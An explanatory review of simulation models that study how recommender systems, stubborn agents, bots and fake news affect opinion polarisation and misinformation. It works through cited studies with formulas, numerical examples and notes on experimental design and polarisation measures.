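The extremist outlet was most successful in open-minded populations, and with a bound of 0.5 it attracted everyone. Where the bound was lower, algorithmic bias weakened the outlet. Agents on the far side mostly met one another rather than those the outlet had already won over, so they formed a lasting opposition. Pansanella and colleagues therefore describe the bias as a partial protection against propaganda. But it also protects agents from a moderate outlet, and the moderate cluster shrank as the bias grew. With a more balanced set of outlets, open-minded populations tended to remain undecided.

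### When clicks train the recommender

A real recommender has no direct access to opinions and has to infer them from behaviour, which its own recommendations may have changed. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled this feedback for one user of a news site. Every article supports one of two positions, +1 or −1. The user's opinion $x$, between −1 and 1, changes with each headline:

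$$x(t+1) = a\,x(0) + b\,x(t) + c\,p(t)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the article's position, and the weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ add up to 1. The user is partly stubborn, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The user clicks on an article with probability $(1 + x\,p)/2$, so a user with $x = 0.3$ clicks on 65 per cent of positive articles and 35 per cent of negative ones.

The recommender tries each position once. From then on it shows whichever has the higher click rate so far, except that with a small probability $e$ it shows the other one to keep learning. If the positive position stays ahead, the average article is at $(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e$, and the user's average opinion comes to rest at

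$$x^* = \frac{a\,x(0) + c\,(1-2e)}{a + c}$$

If the negative position stays ahead, the plus sign becomes a minus. For a user who starts at 0.3, with $a$ and $c$ both 0.15, the formulas give these results:

| Chance of showing the less successful position | If positive articles lead: opinion, click rate | If negative articles lead: opinion, click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60, 77% | −0.30, 64% |
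| 25% | 0.40, 60% | −0.10, 53% |
| 50% (no personalisation) | 0.15, 50% | 0.15, 50% |

With these weights, a user whose starting view is between −0.9 and 0.9 can end up on either side, depending on a few early clicks. If the starting view has twice the weight of the article, the range narrows to between −0.45 and 0.45, and the recommender mostly shows users with stronger views what they already believed.

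More randomness reduces the effect on opinions, but it also reduces the platform's clicks. For a user who starts at 0, the shift in opinion is proportional to $1-2e$ and the extra clicks are proportional to $(1-2e)^2$, so halving the shift removes three quarters of the extra clicks. A company that earns money from clicks would have little reason to add randomness voluntarily.

In most of Rossi and colleagues' simulations, the user became more extreme. This result depends on the supply of articles, which all sit at the ends of the scale. If the recommender could find an article at exactly 0.3, this user would stay at 0.3. The researchers had the user absorb every headline, clicked or not, so that any bias in the final opinion must come from the recommender and not from the user skipping unwelcome news. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes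 the model as one of the first to cover the complete loop, but the model has only one user, so it cannot show what happens when friends share articles.

### Selecting the posts from friends

In *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation*, Perra and Rocha keep the network fixed and use a recommender to select which of its friends' opinions each agent sees. It selects them at random, by how recent they are, or by how well they fit the agent's current belief. Filtering could make polarisation worse, but the arrangement of friendships was a key factor. Camps formed more easily in networks where an agent's friends tended to know one another and few links led to distant parts of the network. Compact camps were harder to form where friendships were random and some agents had far more links than others.

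The simulations also included a recommender that moderately promoted one opinion to everyone, which could quickly reverse the majority. Such a recommender does not favor similar opinions, so a study that varies only $\gamma$ would not detect this kind of influence. Ranking can also change how far false items spread, even if the network stays the same.

### Recommending new links

Platforms commonly suggest people with whom a user already shares friends. Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) found in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* that this alone can lead to polarisation. The recommender creates tight-knit communities whose members hear little from outside, so different opinions can persist in different communities. It uses no information about opinions, and nobody in the model has to avoid disagreement for this to happen.

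Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, combined this kind of recommendation with one based on opinions. The probability that the recommender links agent $i$ to agent $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \rho H_{ij} + (1-\rho) S_{ij}$$

$H_{ij}$ is larger when the two opinions are closer, and $S_{ij}$ is larger when the two agents share more friends. The parameter $\rho$ sets the weight of opinions. Two exponents, $\beta$ for opinions and $\eta$ for shared friends, control how strongly the recommender favours the best match. Apart from a small noise term, a candidate with four shared friends is 4 times as likely to appear as one with a single shared friend when $\eta$ is 1, and 64 times as likely when $\eta$ is 3. In each round, every agent accepts one new link and drops an old one at random.

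All agents then update their opinions together:

$$x_i(t+1) = 0.99\,x_i(t) + 0.1 \times \text{average of } \tanh(0.3\,x_j(t)) \text{ over } i\text{'s friends}$$

The tanh function limits the influence of very extreme friends. Without influence from friends, opinions fade towards 0, but friends who agree reinforce each other. If everybody is at 2, everybody moves to 2.03 in the next round, and the whole population continues to about 9.95. Consensus in this model therefore means that everyone holds the same extreme opinion. The researchers define polarisation as the standard deviation of opinions, which can be low even when opinions are extreme, so they also report the average distance from neutral.

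Both kinds of recommendation split the population when they were strong enough. Opinion-based links produced two groups of similar size with no links between them, starting at exponents of around 1. Links based on shared friends required exponents above 1 and produced one large group and many small opposing ones. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) reports a similar break-up in a voter model, where the network broke into many pieces and ended up more polarised when agents could form replacement links only with friends of friends, instead of with anyone who shared their opinion.

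Combining opinion similarity with shared friends worked better than using either alone. When the preference for similar opinions was strong, giving between a quarter and half of the weight to shared friends kept the network connected. Two moderate camps then coexisted, and opinions were least extreme. This worked best when $\eta$ was below 0.4. At 0.4, a candidate with ten shared friends is only about 2.5 times as likely to be recommended as a candidate with one, so the recommender chooses almost at random among friends of friends. Some of the benefit may come from this randomness rather than from the shared friends.

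*Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization* (Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet, 2021) simulates several link recommenders on real Twitter networks, with agents following the DeGroot rule. Here too the results were mixed, as some recommenders increased polarisation and others reduced it.

### Does the network or the opinion split first?

Two runs can end in the same two camps but reach them in a different order. Opinions may divide first, with people then unfollowing their opponents, or people may sort themselves into like-minded circles while opinions are still spread out, with the camps drifting apart later. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) studied what determines the order.

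Each of the 500 simulated agents follows 15 others and sees 10 recommended posts per round. An agent moves towards the average of all posts within its confidence bound, by an amount that depends on an influence parameter $\alpha$. With probability $q$, it also unfollows somebody it disagrees with and follows whoever wrote a recommended post it agrees with. Even with random recommendations, whether opinions or the network split first depended on $\alpha$ and $q$. When $q$ was 0.025, opinions split first at an $\alpha$ of 0.05, and the network split first at an $\alpha$ of 0.005.

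When the two speeds were comparable, recommending the posts closest to an agent's own opinion made the network more likely to split first. This is probably because, under the averaging rule, these posts slow the agent's change of opinion but not its unfollowing. For example, if an agent follows six people within its bound, whose posts lie 0.2 to its right on average, it moves by $0.2\alpha$ without recommendations. If the recommender adds ten posts that match the agent's own opinion, the average distance falls to $(6 \times 0.2 + 10 \times 0)/16 = 0.075$, and the agent moves by only $0.075\alpha$.

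In runs that ended in consensus, the same recommender also reduced polarisation before they reached it. A modeller who measured polarisation only halfway through might therefore conclude that the biased recommender was beneficial.

Reposting had a surprisingly large effect. Nearly all runs in which the network split first still ended in consensus when agents could not repost, but many ended in lasting camps when they could. A repost can bring a distant opinion into a like-minded circle, and the agent who sees it may then unfollow the friend who shared it. Agents in these runs replaced friends 34 per cent more often when they could repost. These results all come from a single confidence bound of 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the order might change in a more open-minded population.

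### Designs meant to reduce clustering

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing recommendations on a user's social surroundings instead of the user alone. The recommender averages the opinions of the user and everyone up to $d$ steps away in the network, then offers the five content creators closest to that average. If a user's opinion is 0.8 and their two friends are at 0.5 and 0.2, the recommender selects creators near 0.8 when $d$ is 0 and near 0.5 when $d$ is 1. Users are partly stubborn, and creators gradually adapt to their audiences.

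In simulations with 600 users and 50 creators, a $d$ of 0 produced distinct clusters around creators. A $d$ of 6 reduced the clustering but also lowered satisfaction considerably, while a $d$ of 3 removed much of the clustering and kept satisfaction high. The best value will differ between networks. The average user here had 11 incoming links, so if links were random, three steps would cover nearly all 600 users ($11^3$ is 1,331), and a $d$ of 3 would hardly differ from a $d$ of 6. A $d$ of 3 worked as a compromise because users were mostly linked to people with similar opinions.

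The team also tried a $d$ of 3 on a Facebook network of 4,039 users. The friendships were real, but the researchers assigned artificial opinions, giving similar ones to members of the same community. Schüepp and colleagues also assume that satisfaction is closeness between the content and the user's opinion, so any move towards diversity must lower it. People who enjoy surprise or a good argument would not fit this definition. In *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, though, simulated users with a taste for novelty ended up no less polarised than others.

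A recommender can also try to move everyone to a chosen opinion, for example in a campaign for healthier diets. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, compared sending everyone the same message with sending each person a different one. An agent at $x$ combines its neighbours' opinions with its response to a message at $u$, which is

$$\psi(x,u) = u\,e^{-\alpha(u-x)^2}$$

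The goal is to bring everyone to 1, but a larger $\alpha$ makes agents less receptive to distant messages. With an $\alpha$ of 4 and a constant message of up to 0.78, agents who all agree can settle only at the message itself. Above that value, there are two stable outcomes. If the message is 0.9, a population that already agrees on an opinion above about 0.55 moves to 0.9, while one that starts lower ends up near 0.05. A message of 0.5 would bring both populations to 0.5.

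However, the second outcome comes from how the formula treats rejection. When a message is too distant, $\psi$ is close to 0, so the agent moves towards neutral instead of keeping its opinion. If rejection left opinions unchanged, the population would still approach 0.9, though perhaps extremely slowly. Before applying the warning about strong messages to a real campaign, a modeller would need evidence that people who reject a message become more neutral.

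Personal messages avoid the problem because they stay close to each agent's opinion. With the same $\alpha$, the best message is 0.35 for an agent at 0 and 0.68 for one at 0.5, and it rises as the agent's opinion rises. Grünter and colleagues prove that this brings every agent to 1 from any starting opinion. If the sender doesn't know exactly how receptive people are, assuming they are less receptive is safer than sending messages too far ahead of their opinions, though it slows the campaign. The same method would work equally well for propaganda, provided the sender could observe each person's opinion.

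### Why the models disagree

*Consensus or conflict?*, a review from September 2026, found no uniform relationship between recommenders and polarisation across simulations, experiments and audits. Much of the disagreement between simulations comes from their update rules. According to *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, Mäs and Bischofberger found that whether personalisation increases polarisation depends largely on the opinion model.

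The effect of recommender bias reverses most clearly under distancing, for example when agents repel each other if they are more than 0.4 apart. Without bias, an agent at 0.3 might be equally likely to meet an ally at 0.4 or an opponent at 0.8, so half of its meetings would push it outwards. With Sîrbu and colleagues' bias at a $\gamma$ of 1.6, only about one in fourteen would. The bias that split a bounded-confidence population now slows polarisation, and it may prevent it if allies pull moderates together in the meantime. IAST's *Should we burst our filter bubbles?* makes this argument against schemes that match people with political opponents.

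Argument exchange has the opposite implication. *Differentiation without Distancing* suggests that link suggestions and personalised search could strengthen the preference for similar partners that this mechanism needs, without users wanting or noticing it.

| Model | Effect of favouring similar opinions | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Deffuant model with a small bound | more clusters | agents ignore distant opinions |
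| Deffuant model with no effective bound | slower consensus | every meeting brings agents closer |
| distancing | slower or no polarisation | opponents repel each other |
| argument exchange | more polarisation | allies share one-sided arguments |
| Pansanella and colleagues' extremist outlet | fewer converts | one outlet needs agents to spread its view |
| Rossi and colleagues' news reader | more extreme opinions | all articles are at the ends of the scale |

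Santos and colleagues also tested mixed populations, in which some agents move toward opposing opinions when they encounter them and others move away. Linking agents with few friends in common moderated opinions in these populations. This is encouraging for platforms, which are unlikely to know how each user responds, but the result depends on the proportion of each type.

Sîrbu and colleagues cite a study in which a preference for similar friends made consensus easier in the Deffuant model, the reverse of their own finding. They suggest the results differ because agents with distant opinions never met in that study but occasionally met in theirs. It isn't obvious why rare contact would hinder consensus more than no contact, since contact in this model can only bring agents closer.

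Sîrbu and colleagues compare their biased recommender with random meetings, but people also prefer similar company when no software is involved. If people already chose partners as if $\gamma$ were 1, they would pick the nearer of two partners at distances 0.1 and 0.4 in 80 per cent of cases, and a recommender with a $\gamma$ of 1.6 would raise this only to 90 per cent. To estimate the recommender's effect, a modeller should compare it with the meetings people would have chosen without it.

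## Adding fake news

Most opinion-dynamics models don't include a true state of the world, so an agent with an opinion of 0.7 about a tax can't be mistaken. A stubborn agent that keeps promoting 0 could represent a liar or an honest campaigner, since the equations are the same for both, and calling it "fake news" doesn't change what the model can show. To study misinformation, a modeller can add a true state and measure how far beliefs end up from it, follow a false story as it passes from agent to agent, or label posts as true or false and count how often the recommender shows each kind. These methods measure error, sharing and exposure respectively, and a population can do badly on one and well on another.

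### Measuring beliefs against a true state

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2009), in *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, define the truth as the average of everyone's starting beliefs. Each agent holds a small piece of the evidence, and the population would be right if it could pool them. When two ordinary agents meet, both adopt the average of their beliefs. Some agents are "forceful", however. When agent $i$ meets a forceful agent $j$, only agent $i$ may move:

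$$x_i \rightarrow \epsilon x_i + (1-\epsilon)x_j, \qquad x_j \rightarrow x_j$$

Here $\epsilon$, at most 0.5, is the weight agent $i$ keeps on its own belief. Unlike a zealot, a forceful agent sometimes listens to others, so the population still reaches consensus. Without forceful agents, averaging preserves the mean belief and everyone ends up at the truth. Forceful agents make the consensus depend on who happened to meet whom first.

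Suppose two agents start at 0 and 1, so the truth is 0.5. In 80 per cent of their meetings the agent at 1 is forceful and the other moves halfway towards it, and in the remaining 20 per cent they average. If they average at the first meeting, they agree on 0.5. If they average after one forceful meeting, they agree on 0.75, and after two, on 0.875. Over many runs the mean of the values they agree on is 0.83, an error of 0.33.

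A forceful agent's position in the network matters as much as its behaviour. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with six agents in two groups of three, joined by a single link. If the forceful agent influences someone in its own group, the two groups have equal weight in the expected consensus. If it influences someone across the link, each member of its own group has a weight of 1.25/6 and each member of the other group 0.75/6. If the forceful agent's group starts at 1 and the other at 0, the expected consensus is 0.5 in the first case and 0.625 in the second. In a well-connected network, the rest of the population moderates a forceful agent before its views spread far, but in a divided network the agent hears mostly from people it has already influenced.

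The definition of truth limits where this model applies. This definition assumes that the public is collectively right at the start, so all error comes from communication. If most people begin with a false belief about a vaccine, a doctor who corrects them all would count as a source of misinformation.

### Bots that manufacture evidence

Azzimonti and Fernandes (2018), in *Social Media Networks, Fake News, and Polarization*, set the true state $\theta$ independently of what people believe and let new evidence arrive in every round. Each agent keeps two running totals, $a$ for evidence that the true state is high and $b$ for evidence that it is low, and its opinion is $a/(a+b)$. In each round it receives a private signal $s$, which is 1 with probability $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, and updates both totals:

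$$a \rightarrow (1-\omega)(a+s) + \omega\,\bar{a}, \qquad b \rightarrow (1-\omega)(b+1-s) + \omega\,\bar{b}$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the average totals of the contacts it hears from and $\omega$ is the weight it gives them. A bot ignores all evidence and simply adds a fixed number to one of its totals each round, 25 in the main simulations.

For example, an agent with totals of 2 and 2, an opinion of 0.5 and an $\omega$ of 0.5 receives a signal of 0 and hears from one contact. If the contact is an ordinary agent with the same totals, the agent's opinion falls to 0.44, as the evidence suggests it should. If the contact is a bot that also started at 2 and 2 but has run for two rounds, the bot's totals are 52 and 2, and the agent's opinion rises to 0.92. The agent treats the bot's 50 invented signals as 50 observations, so a bot that posts more appears better informed.

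The main simulations had 3,991 agents on a network built to resemble Twitter, with the truth at 0.5 and one bot promoting each end of the opinion scale. Only 15 per cent of agents followed a bot, but the bots could influence the others indirectly, through the people they listened to. Across 1,233 runs with the bots' followers at different positions in the network, the average opinion was 0.51, close to the truth, but individual populations ended anywhere from 0.03 to 0.97.

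Azzimonti and Fernandes measure misinformation as the average squared distance from the truth. It often moved in the opposite direction to polarisation. When one bot was much more influential than the other, it pulled nearly everyone to its side, so the population was wrong but fairly united. Two equally influential bots produced more polarisation but less misinformation, because their errors partly cancelled out. A modeller who recorded only polarisation would therefore have preferred the population with one dominant bot, even though it was more misinformed.

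A confidence bound reduced both problems. It gave the bots less influence early on, so the unbiased signals had time to take effect. Closed-mindedness does better here than in models without a truth, but this depends on every agent receiving honest evidence in every round. The 15 per cent figure is a rough proxy. It comes from a poll in which that share of Americans said they were only a little confident of recognising fake news, and people who are fooled may well feel confident.

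In these simulations, bots that produced more false signals did more damage, though with diminishing returns. However, Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The Strength of Weak Bots*, found that less active bots can have more influence. They added bots to Robert Axelrod's model of culture, in which each agent has several traits and is more likely to copy a contact with whom it already shares many. Suppose an agent shares three of its five traits with a friend, so they influence each other in 60 per cent of their encounters. If a less active bot changes one of the shared traits, the agent and its friend still have two in common, so the agent can pass the new trait on. A very active bot changes all three, which leaves the agent with nothing in common with its friend and unable to influence it.

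The disagreement is about whether people stop listening to a friend whose opinion has changed. To estimate the harm from bots, a modeller therefore has to track both the bots' contacts and those contacts' friends.

### Partisans who stop others from learning

Stubborn people can also keep a population from learning the truth when everyone sees the same evidence. Bu and Melatos (2023), in *Discerning media bias within a network of political allies and opponents*, simulated agents who try to work out a news outlet's political bias. Horstman, Melatos and Farokhi (2025), in *Discerning media bias within a network of political allies*, then derived a formula for the outcome in networks where all agents are allies.

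Suppose 60 per cent of a newspaper's editorials lean right, and agents are unsure whether the figure is 60 or 40. After each editorial, agents use Bayes's rule to update their probabilities, then move a fraction $\mu$ of the way towards the average belief of their allies. Partisans are stubborn agents who are always certain that the figure is 40.

One partisan is enough to prevent the others from settling on the truth. If an agent and its four persuadable allies are certain of the right answer, but its fifth ally is a partisan, then with a $\mu$ of 0.25 the agent gives the wrong answer a probability of 5 per cent after the next exchange. The evidence then lowers this probability, and the partisan raises it again.

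The agents either waver indefinitely or settle on the falsehood. They waver if

$$D > -\log(1-\mu\lambda_p)$$

where $D$ is the average strength of the evidence from one editorial, and $\lambda_p$ measures how exposed the network is to partisans. In a large, dense network with few partisans, $\lambda_p$ is close to their share of the population. For this newspaper, $D = 0.6\ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.081$.

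The condition is easiest to understand when nearly everyone already agrees with the partisans. With each editorial, the evidence then multiplies the remaining doubt by about 1.084 on average, while the partisans multiply it by $1-\mu\lambda_p$. With $\lambda_p = 0.2$ and $\mu = 0.30$, the product is 1.084 × 0.94 = 1.02, so doubt grows and the agents waver. With $\mu = 0.42$, it is 1.084 × 0.916 = 0.99, so doubt dies out. Simulations of a 100-agent network with 20 per cent partisans gave the same two outcomes. Even at $\mu = 0.49$, the highest value simulated, the other agents settled on the falsehood only when partisans made up at least about 15 per cent of the network.

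Wavering agents can spend long spells in agreement with the partisans. A survey taken during such a spell would suggest that the partisans had won. Bu and Melatos found that these spells lengthen as the share of partisans grows and shorten if the partisans disagree with one another.

The agents in this model are good at statistics, but they never notice that one of their allies has ignored hundreds of editorials. They also learn slowly, typically needing about 1,000 editorials, or nearly three years of a daily paper, to find the true bias even without partisans. What they believe after the first few months may therefore be more relevant than the permanent outcome.

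### Following a false story as a contagion

Another approach borrows from epidemiology and puts each agent in one of four states. A susceptible agent has not seen the story, an exposed agent has seen it but not shared it, an infectious agent is sharing it, and a recovered agent has stopped. The main quantity is the average number of new sharers that each sharer produces. If each sharer has 20 followers, and each follower has a 2 per cent chance of sharing the story, the average is 0.4 and the story soon dies out. If the chance is 6 per cent, the average is 1.2 and the story can spread widely.

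Under an opinion rule, the chance that someone shares a story depends on what they already think. Suppose followers who agree with the story share it 8 per cent of the time and those who disagree share it 1 per cent of the time. A sharer with ten followers of each kind produces 0.9 new sharers on average, too few to keep the story going. If all 20 followers agree, the average rises to 1.6. A recommender that sorts people by opinion can therefore spread a story that would otherwise have died out, even if nobody becomes more gullible.

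In *Modeling Fake News Diffusion for a Resilient Social Media Platform*, Maione, Ponsiglione and Primario describe a full design of this kind, which combines the four states with a Friedkin-Johnsen opinion rule that has a confidence bound. Some agents are especially persuasive when they share the story, while experts lower their neighbours' belief in it. They were still testing each part separately and gave no simulation results. Testing the parts first is sensible because the model has so many that testing only the whole would not show which one produced an outcome.

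Oliveira, de Arruda and Moreno (2025), in *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization*, did run a model in which sharing and opinions affect each other. Opinions range from −1 to 1, and every post has a fixed opinion too. At each step a random user either writes a new post or takes the top one from a short memory of what it has received. A user with opinion $b$ publishes a post with opinion $q$ with probability

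$$\cos^2\left(\frac{\pi}{2}|q-b|\right)$$

The probability that a user publishes a post is 1 if the user fully agrees with it, 0.5 at a distance of 0.5 and 0 at a distance of 1. It rises again at greater distances, so users also publish posts from the opposite extreme. The recommender selects which followers receive the post. Each recipient's opinion moves by a fixed step, away from the post with a probability of half the gap between them and towards it otherwise. For example, a follower at −0.5 who receives a post at 0.3 has a 40 per cent chance of moving away. Followers may also replace an account they disagree with.

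Reposting alone could divide users. With all other settings the same, 1,000 users stayed in one group around the centre when every post was new, but split into two opposed camps when only one post in ten was new. In another experiment, users began in two extreme communities and could not change whom they followed. More new content brought them together only if users published what they agreed with and the recommender let enough posts through.

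New posts help in this model because their opinions are random, so many are moderate. If users wrote posts that matched their own views, two extreme communities would produce mostly extreme posts, and the benefit might disappear. The posts also have no truth value, so the model can show how a partisan story spreads, but it represents false and accurate stories in the same way.

### Labelling posts and changing the ranking

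Labelling each post as true or false lets a modeller measure which recommender shows people the most misinformation. *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) compared five recommenders on a simulated platform with 200 users, of whom 7 per cent were bots and 3 per cent influencers. Initially, 10 per cent of the news was false. An agent counted as infected once it engaged with a false item, and could recover after 40 steps.

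| How the recommender chose posts | Average share of agents infected |
|---|---|
| topics that match the user's interests | 26% |
| similarity to posts the user engaged with | 27% |
| posts that similar users engaged with | 40% |
| at random | 41% |
| popularity | 48% |

Popularity ranking did worst, but the model's assumptions favoured this result. False items started with an engagement score of 1.5 and true ones with 1.0, and scores decayed by about 10 per cent per step, so a false item still outranked a new true one after four steps if nobody had interacted with either. It is less clear why matching topics did so much better than random selection, since neither method uses popularity. Jakobsen and colleagues set the proportions of bots, influencers and false news by their own judgement and ran the simulation five times, so the order of the recommenders is more informative than the percentages.

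X published much of the code for its recommender in 2023. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt the part that ranks posts, trained it on posts about the 2024 American election and changed only the last stage. This stage multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results. A reply has a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. Li and Gao had to choose a weight for quote posts, and used 2.

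Adding lets easy reactions make up for missing replies. Suppose the recommender predicts a 10 per cent chance of a reply to one post, 20 per cent of a retweet and 40 per cent of a like. Its score is 1.35 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.75. Another post, with chances of 5, 60 and 95 per cent, also scores 1.75. Li and Gao propose a gate that lowers the score when few replies and quotes are likely:

$$S_{\text{gated}} = S \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R-c)/k}}$$

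Here $R$ is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, $c$ is a threshold, and $k$ sets how sharply the gate closes. With $c = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, the first post keeps a score of 1.17 and the second drops to 0.60.

The gate reduces the exposure of unreliable sources because their posts attract a different mix of reactions. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of all replies, retweets and quotes for posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46 per cent for posts linking to mainstream news. Changing the weights worked much less well. Of 2,083 combinations of weights, 74 per cent shifted exposure towards the low-credibility posts.

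The gate had a modest effect. With a threshold of 2, the low-credibility share of exposure fell by 8 per cent and the mainstream share rose by 6 per cent. These changes imply that the low-credibility share fell from about 44 to about 41 per cent of the total. The paper's title suggests a larger problem than its data show. On the real platform, the average low-credibility post received only a third as many impressions as the average mainstream one.

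The simulation is better grounded than most, since it came close to reproducing that ratio (0.37, against 0.33 in the data). But the labels describe the linked website, not the claim, and about 98 per cent of the posts in the data had no label. The gate also counts an insulting reply as a thoughtful response. Li and Gao kept users and posts fixed, so their results show the immediate effect of the change, but not how people might change what they post once replies become more valuable.

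### Who sees false news, and who believes it

In many of these models, false news spreads widely. Azzimonti and Fernandes scattered the bots' followers at random through the population, and in Jakobsen and colleagues' model at least a quarter of agents were infected on average under every recommender. False news is much more concentrated on real platforms. In *Supersharers of Fake News on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) studied 664,391 registered American voters during the 2020 election. They found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3 per cent, shared 80 per cent of the group's fake news. These 2,107 people reached 5.2 per cent of registered voters on the platform.

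These people did not appear to be bots. They retweeted by hand, persistently and in huge volume, so a modeller should represent them as very active stubborn agents. The simulated population also has to be large enough to include them. 0.3 per cent of 200 agents is less than one, and it takes about 3,200 agents to include ten.

Exposure is also concentrated. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked American users' survey answers to their feeds and found that one per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to the campaign's accounts. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the wider evidence in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* and concluded that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a small fringe strongly motivated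 to seek it out.

The way false posts are distributed among agents can change a model's result even if total exposure stays the same. Suppose 1,000 agents see 1,000 false posts between them, and each post moves an agent a tenth of the remaining distance towards the falsehood. If everyone sees one post, the average agent moves 10 per cent of the way. If ten agents see 700 of the posts and 300 others see one each, the ten are almost completely converted, but the average movement is only 4 per cent. It would be lower still if the ten already believed the falsehood, as people who seek out such material often do. Budak and colleagues argue that the risk of real-world harm is greatest among the heaviest consumers, and the average can hide how much they are affected.

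There is less evidence that exposure changes beliefs by as much as the models assume. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found that people rated a false headline as more accurate if they had seen it once before, even a week earlier. But Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian campaign and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Both findings can be true, because a headline can seem more familiar and plausible without changing anyone's vote. A contagion model that counts every sharer as a believer misses this difference and miscounts people who share a story to mock it.

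A correlation between exposure and belief is weak evidence for persuasion, because people who already hold a belief look for stories that support it. A modeller can check how much this matters by letting opinions determine what agents see while setting the effect of exposure on opinion to zero. If this version matches the data as well as the full model, the data are not evidence that the false stories persuaded anyone.

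## Running the model and measuring the outcome

In a model that combines stubborn agents, fake news and a biased recommender, the agents may split into two camps because of one of these features, or only because two of them act together. The modeller can't always distinguish these explanations by switching off one feature at a time. This requires running the model with all eight combinations of features on and off, which statisticians call a factorial design.

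### All eight combinations

Suppose the outcome is the percentage of runs that end in two camps. The following invented results show the arithmetic:

| Stubborn agents | Fake news | Unbiased recommender | Biased recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10% | 30% |
| no | yes | 10% | 30% |
| yes | no | 20% | 60% |
| yes | yes | 30% | 90% |

In this model, fake news matters only if there are stubborn agents. In the plain model, 10 per cent of runs split with or without fake news. In the complete model, removing fake news lowers the share of runs that split from 90 to 60 per cent. Two researchers who each ran only one of these comparisons could therefore disagree about whether fake news is a serious problem, even if both ran their simulations correctly.

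The separate effect of an ingredient is the average change from switching it on, across the four combinations of the other two. This effect is 35 points for the biased recommender, 30 for stubborn agents and 10 for fake news. An interaction is the amount by which one ingredient changes the effect of another. Fake news adds 20 points on average when there are stubborn agents and nothing when there aren't, so their interaction is 20 points. That interaction is 30 points with the biased recommender and 10 without it, so the three-way interaction is 20 points. A paper that reported only the 10-point separate effect of fake news would give the correct effect for just one of the four combinations of the other ingredients.

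Switching off one factor should not change the population size or the number of messages. To switch off stubbornness, it is better to let the 50 stubborn agents update their opinions like the other agents than to delete them. To switch off fake news, accurate posts should replace the false ones.

### Random seeds and the number of runs

Each repeat of the simulation needs a new random seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator, because the same seed reproduces the same run. The new seed should change the starting opinions, the network and the positions of the stubborn agents, as well as the order of meetings. A hundred runs on a single random network show how much the outcome varies by chance on that network, but the network itself may be unusual.

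If half of 85 runs end in two clusters, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{85}} = 0.054$$

or about 5 points. Another 85 runs with fresh seeds could easily give 45 or 55 per cent. Getting the standard error down to 2 points takes 625 runs.

Measuring an interaction takes more runs than measuring a separate effect, because an interaction combines the errors of more results. With 85 runs for each of the eight combinations in the table, the three-way interaction of 20 points would have a standard error of about 12 points, so the interaction could well be due to chance. With 1,000 runs per combination, the standard error would be below 4 points.

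Randomly assigning traits to agents adds variation between runs. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that its program gives each agent a bias with a certain probability, which is not the same as the actual share of biased agents. If each of 20 agents has a 10 per cent chance of being stubborn, about 12 per cent of runs will have no stubborn agents. A modeller who wants exactly two in every run can assign that number directly.

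### Measures that disagree

For opinions between −1 and 1, variance is the average squared distance from the mean opinion. Extremeness is the average distance from neutral, whichever side an agent is on. The effective number of clusters, which Sîrbu and colleagues used for their biased recommender, counts large clusters more heavily than small ones. A common measure of bimodality, or division into two groups, is Sarle's coefficient:

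$$b = \frac{s^2 + 1}{k}$$

Here $s$ is the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. The kurtosis $k$ is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the variance squared. The coefficient is 1/3 for a bell curve and 1 for a distribution with only two distinct values.

| Population of 500 | Variance | Extremeness | Effective clusters | Bimodality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
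| spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | depends on the grouping rule | 0.56 |
| 250 at −0.5, 250 at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 450 at −0.5, 50 at 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 1 |
| everyone at 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | undefined |
| 250 at −1, 250 at 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

By variance, the even spread is more polarised than the two camps at −0.5 and 0.5, although it has no camps. Starnini and colleagues suggest using the standard deviation of an even spread, 0.577 on this scale, as a dividing line between consensus and polarisation. The two camps have a standard deviation of 0.5, so this rule would classify them as consensus.

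A cluster count depends on how it treats small clusters. *Mathematical measures of societal polarisation* (Adams, White and Araujo, 2022) gives the example of a population with many clusters, one of which holds 85 per cent of the agents. If the rest form 15 clusters of 1 per cent each, a plain count gives 16, while the effective number is 1.38. Neither figure measures how far apart the clusters are. Both also depend on how the clusters are separated, and Adams and colleagues note that results can vary with the clustering algorithm.

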